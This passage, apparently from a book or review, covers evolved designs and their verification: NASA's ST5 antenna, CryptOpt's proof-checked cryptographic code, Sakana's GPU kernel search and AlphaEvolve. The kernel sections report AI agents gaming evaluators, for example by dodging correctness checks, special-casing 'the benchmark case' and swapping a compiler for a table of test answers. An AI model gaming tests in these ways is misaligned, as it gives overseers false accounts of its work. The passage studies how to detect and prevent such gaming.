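In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of some of these projects to review patches as they would any other contribution. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after adjusting for how much such decisions vary. The patches came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rate may differ for newer ones. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, so the rate does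 not measure wrong answers in Qi and colleagues' sense. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

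## An antenna and cryptographic code accepted because they could be checked from outside

Wrong patches could pass GenProg's tests because those tests left much of each program's behaviour unchecked. Some evolved designs can be checked far more thoroughly, so people can reasonably use them without knowing how they work. In 2006 NASA sent an evolved antenna into orbit after measuring its signal in a test chamber. Cryptographic code found by random search can be verified even more strictly, with a machine-checked proof that covers every input.

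### A bent wire for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission flew three satellites that measured the Earth's magnetic field. Each was about half a metre across, weighed 25 kg and carried two antennas, one on top and one on the bottom. A laboratory at New Mexico State University won the antenna contract and used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, a coil of four wires. A separate team evolved an alternative. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first result.

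The mission set numerical requirements that engineers could check by measurement. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide. Its gain had to be at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40° and 80° from straight up, meaning that it sent at least as much power in those directions as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to limit how much of the signal was reflected where the cable meets the antenna. Engineers express this reflection as a ratio that equals 1 when nothing is reflected. The ratio could be at most 1.2 for transmitting, which means about 0.8% of the power is reflected, and 1.5 for receiving, which means about 4%.

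Each candidate was a short program for building one arm of the antenna. One command added a straight piece of wire with a given length and thickness, and three others rotated the direction of the next piece about the x, y or z axis. The program could also branch, which made the wire fork. The software ran the program, copied the arm three times at right angles, and passed the four-armed antenna to NEC4, a simulator of electromagnetic fields. Simulating the whole satellite would have been slow, so the simulation modelled its surface as an endless flat sheet of metal. The team later reanalysed the designs on a sheet with the satellite's real shape and size.

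The fitness function multiplied three numbers, and lower scores were better:

fitness = V × G × O

V combines the two reflection ratios, with an extra penalty for high values. To calculate G, the evaluator added up how far the gain fell short of 0.5 decibels in each of about 800 directions, multiplied the total by 0.1 and added 1. O is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction with a gain below about zero. An antenna that meets every target scores 1.21, because V stops falling once both ratios reach 1.1. If the gain drops to −0.5 decibels in just ten directions, G and O both rise from 1 to 2, and the score quadruples to 4.84. Gain above the target does not improve the score, so a very strong signal in one direction cannot make up for a weak one in another.

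The team took two precautions against differences between the simulated antenna and a real one. It set the target at 0.5 decibels, above the required 0, to allow for errors in the simulator. The evaluator also simulated each design several times, with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness to imitate imprecise manufacturing. It kept the worst score, so a design that worked only with perfect bends did badly.

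The team built the best design and measured it in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues call it fully compliant with the requirements, although the measured reflection was slightly above the limits. They blamed the excess on a mismatch in the test equipment and expected to correct it.

The program that built this antenna was bloated. Two rotations are enough to point a wire in any direction, but the program used up to a dozen in a row. This did no harm, because the satellites would carry only the wire, and its shape doesn't depend on how many rotations were used to reach each direction.

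### A new orbit and a new fitness function

While this antenna was being tested for flight, NASA changed the planned orbit. The satellites would now stay between about 300 and 4,500 km above the Earth instead of climbing to about 35,000 km. They also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels, about a third of the reference power, within 40° of straight up. The evolved antenna could not provide this because its four identical arms cancel one another's signals directly overhead, a direction the old requirements had not covered.

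Linden, Hornby and colleagues described the redesign in 2006. They dropped the forks, which had been hard to build accurately, and used a single arm. They gave each angle of elevation its own target and weight. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the team also replaced the third factor in the score with one that rewarded an even signal all the way round. They changed the software and evolved a new antenna in less than a month, and a prototype met the new requirements in the chamber.

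On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's helices reached 38% efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design also needed no phasing circuit. Its first version took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The efficiency figures may overstate the evolved antenna's advantage, because engineers had shaped the helix's beam for the original orbit, as Carlisle and Webb explain in *Space Technology 5*, a NASA report on the completed mission.

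NASA launched the satellites on 22 March 2006 with one antenna of each kind on board. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011), Hornby, Lohn and Linden call the evolved one the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Carlisle and Webb write that the mission used the evolved antennas extensively and that they performed very well. They also report problems with other components, such as a sun sensor that gave false pulses, which makes their praise somewhat more credible. In *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space*, a company announcement in Microwave Journal, ST5's communications lead, Victor Sank, said that the mission would have specified evolved antennas for all six positions if it had known about the method.

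Nobody can give a reason for each bend in the wire, but a simulator based on known physics can predict how the whole antenna performs. Linden says in the same announcement that such antennas have nearly always worked as simulated when first built. Thompson's circuit was much harder to check because no simulation ever reproduced its behaviour. Antennas are also easy to test thoroughly. They have no memory, so past signals cannot change how they respond, and their gain varies smoothly with direction, so readings every few degrees are unlikely to miss a large change.

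The score left out some things that mattered, including whether the wire would survive the launch. NASA's ordinary qualification programme covered those by testing every component and putting the assembled spacecraft through vibration, shock and vacuum tests.

### Machine code with a proof of equivalence

Web browsers and Bitcoin software protect data with arithmetic on numbers hundreds of bits long. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the software splits each number into pieces and combines them with long sequences of additions and multiplications. Experts often write these sequences by hand, one processor instruction at a time, because ordinary compilers produce slower code. The work is slow, and a mistake can weaken security. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that automates this work.

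CryptOpt starts from a correct program, a plain list of additions, multiplications and similar operations produced by Fiat Cryptography. This tool has a machine-checked proof, and all major web browsers already use code from it. CryptOpt puts the operations in a random order that respects their dependencies and randomly picks a suitable processor instruction for each.

A mutation either moves one operation to another permitted place or replaces an instruction with another that does the same job. CryptOpt then runs the old and new versions repeatedly on the actual processor, in mixed order, and compares their median times. It keeps the new version unless that version is slower. The search uses one parent, one child and no crossover, which is about as simple as evolutionary search can be. A run tries 1,000 mutations from each of 20 random starts, then 180,000 more on the best of them.

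In a small example that computes z² + (y + z)·x + z, two mutations shorten the code from 17 instructions to 11. One moves an addition up by one place, so it can use a carry bit the processor still holds from the previous step. The code no longer has to save and reload that bit.

The finished programs are between 51 and 1,281 instructions long, and a reader can't see any plan in their order. CryptOpt therefore passes the fastest one to a separate checker, which compares it with the original list of operations. The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. If one program computes (a + b) + c and the other c + (b + a), the checker flattens and sorts both sums and gets a + b + c each time. It accepts the code if each output reduces to the same expression in both programs. Kuepper and colleagues proved with the software Coq that whenever the checker accepts, the two programs give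 the same results on all allowed inputs.

Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker may reject programs that are equivalent. Kuepper and colleagues designed it to handle the mutations CryptOpt uses, so they expect it to accept every normal result. A check takes from under a tenth of a second to about five minutes.

The theorem also guarantees that accepted code leaves all other memory untouched and restores the registers that the rest of the software relies on. A test that compared only the answers could miss a program that got them right but overwrote other data. If a bug in the search software produced a wrong program, the checker would reject it, so nobody has to trust the search software to get correct answers.

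An older tool, STOKE, makes random changes that can alter what a program does, and combines correctness and speed in a single score. Kuepper and colleagues tried it on the same functions. It could not handle some, and on most of the others it ran out of time or returned code that was wrong or would not assemble.

Across nine kinds of arithmetic and ten processors, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang. For the arithmetic behind Bitcoin, it was more than 2.5 times as fast as GCC's. It was slightly slower than GCC's for multiplication in two of the larger number systems, perhaps because those programs are so long that one mutation changes the running time too little to measure.

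The gains are much smaller in a complete cryptographic operation, for which experts have already written fast code:

| Software | Processor cycles with hand-written arithmetic | Processor cycles with CryptOpt's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, Curve25519, first version | 530,000 | 524,000 |
| OpenSSL, Curve25519, second version | 455,000 | 461,000 |
| Bitcoin's library, secp256k1 | 547,000 | 527,000 |

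CryptOpt thus roughly matches the experts, and it can do so for each new processor without their help. On the newest Intel processors in the comparison, it produced the fastest versions.

The researchers also ran the search on the Bitcoin library's own C code. The result was almost as fast, at 528,000 cycles, but it has no proof because they had no proven original for the checker to compare it with.

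### Code without loops or secret-dependent timing

CryptOpt's programs contain no loops or branches, so every run finishes and executes the same instructions. They read and write memory only at fixed positions. These restrictions keep the checker simple and remove a danger that the equivalence theorem does not cover.

A program that performs an extra step whenever a bit of a secret key is 1 can give correct answers and still reveal information about the key to an attacker who measures how long it takes. Kuepper and colleagues argue that their code is safe from this attack because neither its sequence of instructions nor its memory addresses depend on secret data, and no mutation can change that. This argument is separate from the machine-checked proof. It assumes that the search software applies only the mutations they describe, although the checker rejects any code that contains a jump.

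### Verification inside the search

CryptOpt checks for equivalence only once, at the end of a run. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) instead uses verification to score candidate programs. A model checker explores every state that a small system can reach, so it covers all possible orders of events. Katz and Peled tried this method on the problem of two processes that share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time.

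Katz and Peled grade each program on four levels for each requirement, from violating it in every possible run to always satisfying it. A pass-or-fail grade would guide the search as poorly as GenProg's single failing test did. A program gets no credit for letting each process take its turn until it reliably keeps two processes from entering the critical section at the same time. The search rediscovered known solutions and found two that may be simpler than Peterson's well-known algorithm.

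Counterexample-driven genetic programming checks short programs without loops using a solver, which either proves that a program meets its specification for all inputs or finds an input for which it fails. Each such input becomes a test for later candidates. One task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without letting an intermediate result overflow.

| Candidate | Result from the solver | Example |
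|---|---|---|
| (X + Y) / 2 | Wrong for large numbers | In 8 bits, 200 + 100 rolls over to 44, which gives 22 instead of 150 |
| X/2 + Y/2, each rounded down | Wrong if both numbers are odd | 3 and 5 give 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4 |
| (X and Y) + (X xor Y)/2, rounded down | Correct for every input | 3 and 5 give 1 + 3 = 4 |

Here "and" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "xor" keeps those that are 1 in only one. These tests guide the search, but the final decision depends on the solver's check, which covers all inputs.

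The method is weaker for programs that must work with any number of processes, since no general method can verify all such programs. Katz and Peled accept one once it has passed enough checks at particular sizes, which is strong evidence but not proof. They used this version of the method to repair a real communication protocol, evolving corrections to its code alongside network layouts that made it fail.

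### Regehr's rule and where it fails

After reading an early GenProg paper, John Regehr, a computer scientist whose group looks for bugs in compilers, proposed that software may be evolved if people can verify its correctness from outside and will not have to understand, modify or maintain its logic. He had first considered a ban on evolving critical software, but rejected it because he thought evolved valve timings were fine in a car engine if engineers could check them independently, and that some non-critical software should never be evolved.

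The antenna and the cryptographic code both fit the rule, and both were critical. The satellites needed their antennas to communicate with the ground, and an error in the cryptographic arithmetic could expose encrypted data. When the orbit changed, the team changed the fitness function and ran the search again instead of reshaping the old antenna. CryptOpt's users can likewise rerun the search for a new processor. People can therefore maintain a design that nobody understands by maintaining the list of requirements, the evaluator and the final check.

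The opacity of these designs was tolerable partly for reasons the rule leaves out. The final check was separate from the score used in the search. The antenna team scored simulated antennas and then measured a real one, and CryptOpt scores code by its running time, which its checker ignores. Feldt's extra landings were run on the original simulator, so they were not a separate check in this sense.

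The check also has to cover the conditions of use, and it must be stricter when an adversary can choose them. Attackers look for the one input that breaks a cryptographic program, so only a proof that covers every input is sufficient. Closely spaced measurements are enough for an antenna, because nobody is choosing conditions to exploit its weakest angle. Both checks remain valid because neither design changes afterward. If a design could alter itself in use, its earlier results would no longer apply.

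Even a proof can fail if the software or assumptions behind it contain a mistake. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, has a very good record. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that an automatic testing tool found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system underlying Clang, but none in CompCert's verified parts. Users have still found bugs in CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces them to the compiler's specification and unproven parts, especially the last stage, which prints the processor instructions. CryptOpt's proof also depends on a written model of what each instruction does. As *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) points out, proofs apply to idealised descriptions, but stray particles can change the contents of real memory.

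Specifications contain mistakes too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined C code from Amazon Web Services that engineers had already verified, and found significant bugs in the specifications. In one case, a simplified stand-in for another function had hidden an error. Another bug led Amazon to audit related libraries, where it found many similar problems.

An external check can't catch a violation of a requirement that nobody has thought of. Code could pass an equivalence proof and still leak its key through timing, and CryptOpt avoids this only because cryptographers already knew about timing leaks. The first ST5 antenna passed its gain test even though it had a blind spot overhead. If NASA had changed the orbit but kept the old requirements, the antenna would have passed again and then performed badly in space.

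Most software also lacks a specification as complete as CryptOpt's, for which the slow original program defines exactly what the fast one must compute. GenProg could not use the original program this way because that program contained the bug GenProg was trying to fix. Programmers who repair PHP by hand rely on their knowledge of what its users expect, and nobody has written most of that down in a form a checker could use. Some mathematical problems are as well defined as CryptOpt's, so researchers can combine evolutionary search with proof software there.

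## GPU programs evolved against a faulty evaluator

CryptOpt scores its code by speed and leaves correctness to a separate proof. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that also evolved fast code, for graphics processors, but used the same evaluator to check each program's answers and measure its speed. Some of the winning programs scored well because of a fault in that evaluator. Other researchers have since measured how often searches like this produce gains that disappear in real use.

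### The AI CUDA Engineer

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so faster kernels make the networks cheaper to train and run. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) calls kernel writing a concrete bottleneck in AI development. Most researchers use ready-made kernels from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. An expert can often write a faster kernel for a particular job in CUDA, the programming platform for NVIDIA's GPUs, but such experts are scarce.

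*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's system, an evolutionary search that used language models instead of random edits to produce new candidates. The models first translated a PyTorch operation into a working kernel. In each later round, they received up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and proposed four new ones. They were sometimes prompted to combine earlier kernels, which is a form of crossover. The evaluator timed each proposal on a GPU and compared its output with PyTorch's. An archive of successful kernels supplied examples for related tasks.

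The tasks came from KernelBench, a public collection of 250 operations. The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them. The median speed-up was 1.52 times for those 186 and 1.34 times for all 250. In its publicity, the company emphasised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, which only some operations reached. One example is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, with a reported speed-up of about 57 times (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

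Sakana also published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, so outsiders could test them. Outsiders soon found that one was about three times slower than the code it was meant to replace. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, recounts that a Twitter user traced the false results to a memory-handling fault in the evaluator, which had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Within days Sakana confirmed this, apologised and promised a revised paper. It said the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks.

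The company had already found a similar problem. According to Halfacree, it had thrown out some early results because the kernels reused answers left over from a PyTorch run. A kernel whose measured speed was falsely high could also influence later candidates, because the software showed the models the fastest kernels as examples.

### The corrected results

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. Their updated system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when they left out 88 tasks with faulty designs. The 1.49 average is not directly comparable with the original median of 1.52, because the revised system used newer models and the researchers averaged the results differently.

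Some of the faulty tasks had outputs that were all close to zero, so a wrong answer could fall within the permitted tolerance. In others, the PyTorch reference did unnecessary work. For example, one reference multiplied by every entry of a diagonal matrix, including the zeros off the diagonal. A kernel that skipped the zeros ran 51 times faster. The kernel was correct and the speed-up was real, but most of it came from the reference's inefficiency, which a programmer could have fixed in PyTorch.

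Another kernel ran more than 120 times faster on a task whose answer did not depend on its input. The task ended by converting a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, but the list contained only one number, so the proportion was always 1. The kernel just wrote out that constant. A proof of equivalence like CryptOpt's could not have exposed the mistake in the choice of task, because the kernel matched the reference.

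The revised paper introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. It checks each kernel with several sets of inputs and starting values, times it in more than one way, and includes the calculations networks need for training as well as ordinary use. The best speed-up on its tasks was about 2.5 times for ordinary use, with smaller gains for training. The search still timed each kernel at a single input size, which led to overfitting. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed at sizes the search had not used, but those for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept their advantage.

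Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, has revised the collection too. *KernelBench v0.1* notes that METR's quality filters had removed 43 of the original tasks. In very short runs, launching a kernel can take far longer than running it, so the new version uses much larger inputs, which lengthen one simple operation from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7.

### Gains on the test and gains in use

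The most widely quoted rates come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the company Weco AI. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later and separate study of larger programs, reprints that paper in an appendix.

In the workshop paper, every task had a public score, which guided the search, and a private score, which only the researchers saw. For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the private score was the training speed of a complete neural network with the kernel installed. For ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of scheduling, packing and similar puzzles, the public score covered a few instances of each problem and the private score covered the full set. Three language models worked on each task for 100 steps, with three trials per setting.

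The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. These totals include runs in which the models reviewed their own work. Without such reviews, the rates were:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
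| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Anyone who installed one of these kernels on the strength of its public score would usually have gained nothing. But the definition records only that a gain disappeared, and the cause may be innocent. An operation that takes up a share s of a program's running time, and becomes σ times faster, saves only

s × (1 − 1/σ)

of the total. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives the example of a kernel that is 1.235 times faster at an operation that takes 3% of the time. It saves about 0.6%, which small variations in timing could easily hide. *FastKernels* (2026), which tests kernels inside working AI software, found that speed-ups of up to 6.6 times shrank to at most 1.25 for the whole program. Some kernels also failed outright, and only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly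 without changes.

The ALE-Bench rate, by contrast, measures overfitting. It counts programs whose gains on the public score disappeared on the private score, which used more instances of the same kind of problem. The workshop paper acknowledges the overfitting but still counts these cases as reward hacking.

### Separating gaming from overfitting

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) looked for the cause of each failure. Three language models wrote Apple GPU kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. The search kept one kernel at a time and replaced it whenever a new one scored higher. Each kernel was usually scored on three configurations, such as particular input sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego timed the final kernel on a configuration the search had not used.

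Of 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel, 16 (30%) fell short of that margin on the held-out configuration. The table gives speed-ups relative to the starting kernel, so a figure below 1 means the evolved kernel was slower.

| Cause of failure | Kernels | Example: speed-up during search | Speed-up on held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the tested configurations at the expense of others | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
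| Errors in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
| Overfitted to typical sizes or data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement on the hardware | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The first example came from Claude Opus 4.7. Every configuration in the search had a certain parameter set to 2. The kernel checked the parameter, ran a highly tuned routine if it was , and otherwise used a slower one. The tuned route appears in the model's notes as "the benchmark case". The instructions were to write a general kernel, but the new one was slower than the original whenever the parameter was not 2. Programmers often write special code for common cases, which is fine if the general code still works well.

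The overfitted example contained no such branch. It worked well on evenly spread data like those used in the search, but lost nearly all its advantage when a few values became much more common than the rest. Nothing had gone wrong in the last row. The starting kernel was already about as fast as the chip's memory allowed, so there was little room to improve it.

Gallego classes the first two rows as gaming, which makes 11 of the 53 apparent wins. Nobody had told the models to game the test. The boundaries between categories are uncertain. A language model assigned the categories, and a second one, working separately, agreed on 15 of 21 cases, or 18 when the only choice was between gamed and harmless. The 30% is a rough estimate because the study ran each pairing of model and task only once, on one type of chip.

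### More steps, larger gaps

In the workshop paper's KernelBench runs, the gap between public and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The main text defines this gap as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a real gain, but the abstract calls it the percentage of reward hacking. The gap would understate hacking if some kernels speed up the full network without improving the public score, because those kernels narrow the gap without reducing the number of hacked results. This could explain why the gap after 100 steps is smaller than the overall hacking rate of 73.8%.

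The researchers suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements, so later ones increasingly select changes that help only the public score. Longer searches had a similar effect in *SpecBench*, whose 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, while its held-out tests combine features, as the written instructions require. The difference between the two pass rates remained with more steps, and the worst cases often became worse.

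One of those tasks was to write a C compiler. An agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, the agent produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

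Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when a test combined them. These programs were incomplete, but nothing in them was designed to fool a test. For example, a database program's code for grouping records might be unable to use columns from two joined tables.

Gallego also proves a limit on how far feedback can inflate a score. Suppose the evaluator picks N configurations at random from those that will occur in use and returns k bits of information during the search. Whatever strategy the search follows, the probability that any candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than r is at most β, where

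r = B × √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

and B is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. The reason resembles the arithmetic of GenProg's wrong patches. Each extra bit of feedback doubles the number of paths the search can take, and so the number of candidates that might pass by luck.

The value of k is 10 for a ten-round search that learns only whether each candidate beat the current one. With three configurations and β at 5%, r is 1.33 times the whole scale, so the formula guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing that the score is accurate to within a tenth of the scale would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the evaluator returns detailed timings as Gallego's did. These are worst-case figures, and a real search may inflate its score much less, but three configurations are still far too few to make the winning score trustworthy by itself.

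### What the remedies achieved

The workshop paper had the model review its own search for signs of reward hacking. The software passed any warning on to later prompts but left the score unchanged. Reviews happened either at random, after a fixed share of steps, or whenever the public score reached a new high.

| Review | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
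| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new high | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new high score helped most on KernelBench and did the most harm on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when 10% and 20% do not, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Changing the agent may help more than reviewing its steps, since *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined over successive versions of an agent that rewrote itself.

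Written prohibitions have not worked reliably either. In one setting of *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), gaming attempts rose from 50 to 95 after the researchers added instructions against gaming. Checks on the finished kernels worked better. Without them, the average speed-up in that setting would have appeared to be 5.34× instead of 2.85×. One of these checks compares a kernel's running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. A kernel that runs faster than this limit must be skipping work, but the check seldom flagged one, because a kernel can easily show a false gain and still be slower than the limit.

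In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some kernels appeared more than 1,000 times faster because the evaluator reused its inputs, which allowed the kernels to return stored answers. Generating new random inputs for every timed run would also prevent this kind of error. It would not have helped with the task whose answer was always the same, and it would not expose a routine tuned to one input size if every random input had that size.

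People can also inspect the most suspicious results. *KernelClaw* (2026) describes a manual review of every kernel with a speed-up above 10, which removed two that took shortcuts or left out part of the calculation. That threshold misses a false speed-up of 1.5. Language models can read far more kernels than people can. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) found them highly effective at spotting clear cases of reward hacking in ordinary programming tasks, where held-out tests added little. The results are weaker for GPU kernels. The three checkers that Lange and colleagues developed were right 73% to 82% of the time on small sets of kernels, half correct and half faulty, so they are useful for filtering out bad candidates before testing but can't replace the tests.

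Reading the code would also not have revealed some of Gallego's worst faults, which were found only by running the kernels on new configurations. One kernel contained no special branch, but in the held-out configuration its new routine needed too much of the chip's fastest memory, so it ran at a third of the original speed. Another contained a constant that was wrong by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

Adding more tests to the search gave mixed results in *SpecBench*. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap for one database program fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Apparently, the agent could build the database program once the tests covered these combinations, but the larger set of tests placed conflicting requirements on the compiler's tightly connected code.

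Held-out tests work only if the search cannot predict them. Gallego accidentally named the held-out configuration in three task descriptions, and several winning kernels contained special code for it. When he repeated those searches without naming it, the special code disappeared. The overall pass rate hardly changed, but one kernel's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original's to 0.68 times. A model can also guess an unnamed configuration if it comes from a short list of published standards, so Gallego recommends unusual values, such as a grid width of 1,536 where programmers would expect a power of two.

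He also recommends timing kernels on the held-out configuration, not only checking their answers. Of the nine kernels tuned for the tested configurations, eight gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the kernel they were meant to improve.

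## AlphaEvolve: readable programs in mathematics and in Google's own systems

People could read Gallego's kernels line by line, but some of their faults showed up only on inputs the search had not used. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also evolves readable code, but for a much wider range of problems. Mathematicians have found new results with it, though they first had to close many loopholes in their evaluators. Google also uses evolved code in its data centres and in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses.

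### A language model in place of random edits

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *AlphaEvolve*. A user supplies a first program that works but can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve stores scored programs in a database. In each round, it picks a parent and a few other programs and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and the user's advice. Gemini responds with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator scores the result.

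The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a version in which only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the database. Evaluating one candidate can take up to about 100 hours of computing, so users can set small tests that a program must pass before it gets the large ones.

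Classical genetic programming needs a person to define the possible mutations in advance, and most of the resulting changes are useless. A language model has learned from a lot of human code, so a single edit can introduce a whole known method. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of model outputs on a problem, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. Selection still matters, since the results were much worse when Novikov and colleagues switched off the evolution and gave the model the same initial program every time.

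The edits look like a programmer's work. One program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) contains a term that, according to its comment, encourages entries to be whole numbers or multiples of one half. Nobody could give a similar explanation for node 200,000 in one of Langdon's trees. But the network that wrote the edit is opaque, and the evaluator ignores comments, so a false comment doesn't make a program less likely to survive. Another passage in the same program replaces some values at random, which encourages exploration, according to its comment. To find out whether it helps, somebody would have to delete the passage and run the program again.

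### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The goal in most of them was to find an object, such as a set of points or a function, that beats the best known one on some numerical measure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team took a day or two, often in fields where they were not experts.

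For most problems, the researchers evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than evolving the object directly. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored the best object it found. Each program could start from the best object found so far, so the final result often came from a chain of different programs. The chain is hard to interpret, but this matters little if people can check the object by itself.

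Some of AlphaEvolve's results can be checked more thoroughly than others. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. The evaluator rounds every entry in the method to a whole number or half-integer, so no numerical error remains. A computer can then prove the method correct for all such matrices by expanding the 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with their correct values.

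Another result is an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Computer arithmetic left tiny overlaps in it, so the researchers had to prove separately that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Some new sets of points on a sphere still lack such a proof and remain candidates, which the researchers accepted because the error was below 0.00000001.

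In one case the search helped the researchers find their own mistake. They believed they knew exactly which versions of an inequality about polynomials were true, and asked AlphaEvolve for counterexamples to the others. It found none for some of them. The researchers then realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

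### A score above the proven maximum

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some of these faults arise when a condition must hold everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at sample points. For example, (x − 0.5)² − 0.1 is positive at every whole number, so an evaluator that tested only whole numbers would accept it as positive everywhere, although it equals −0.1 at x = 0.5.

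A similar fault spoiled the first problem the team attempted. It concerns the overlap between a function f, which is never negative, and a copy of f shifted by a distance t. The aim is to keep the overlap large for every shift from 0 to 1, compared with the square of the total area under f:

score = (smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1) / (∫ f(x) dx)²

Mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411, and the best known function scored about 0.37. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates to get an impossibly high score.

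An invented example shows how this can happen. Let f be 1 between 0 and 2, and 0 everywhere else. Its area is 2. The overlap is smallest at a shift of 1, where it equals 1, so the score is 1/2² = 0.25. Now suppose the evaluator estimates the area from samples at certain points, and f is changed so that it drops to zero in an extremely narrow notch at half of those points. The true area hardly changes, but the estimate drops from 2 to 1. If the evaluator uses other sample points for the overlap, that estimate stays at 1 and the score becomes 1/1² = 1, which is four times the true score and more than twice the proven maximum.

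The theorem made it easy to see that these results were false, but a function that exploited the same fault to score 0.38 would have looked like a discovery.

The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The step heights determine both integrals exactly, so the score can't miss anything between sample points. They had already used step functions successfully on similar problems. In one, the best function has 50,000 steps and is too irregular to plot clearly, but anyone can recompute its score.

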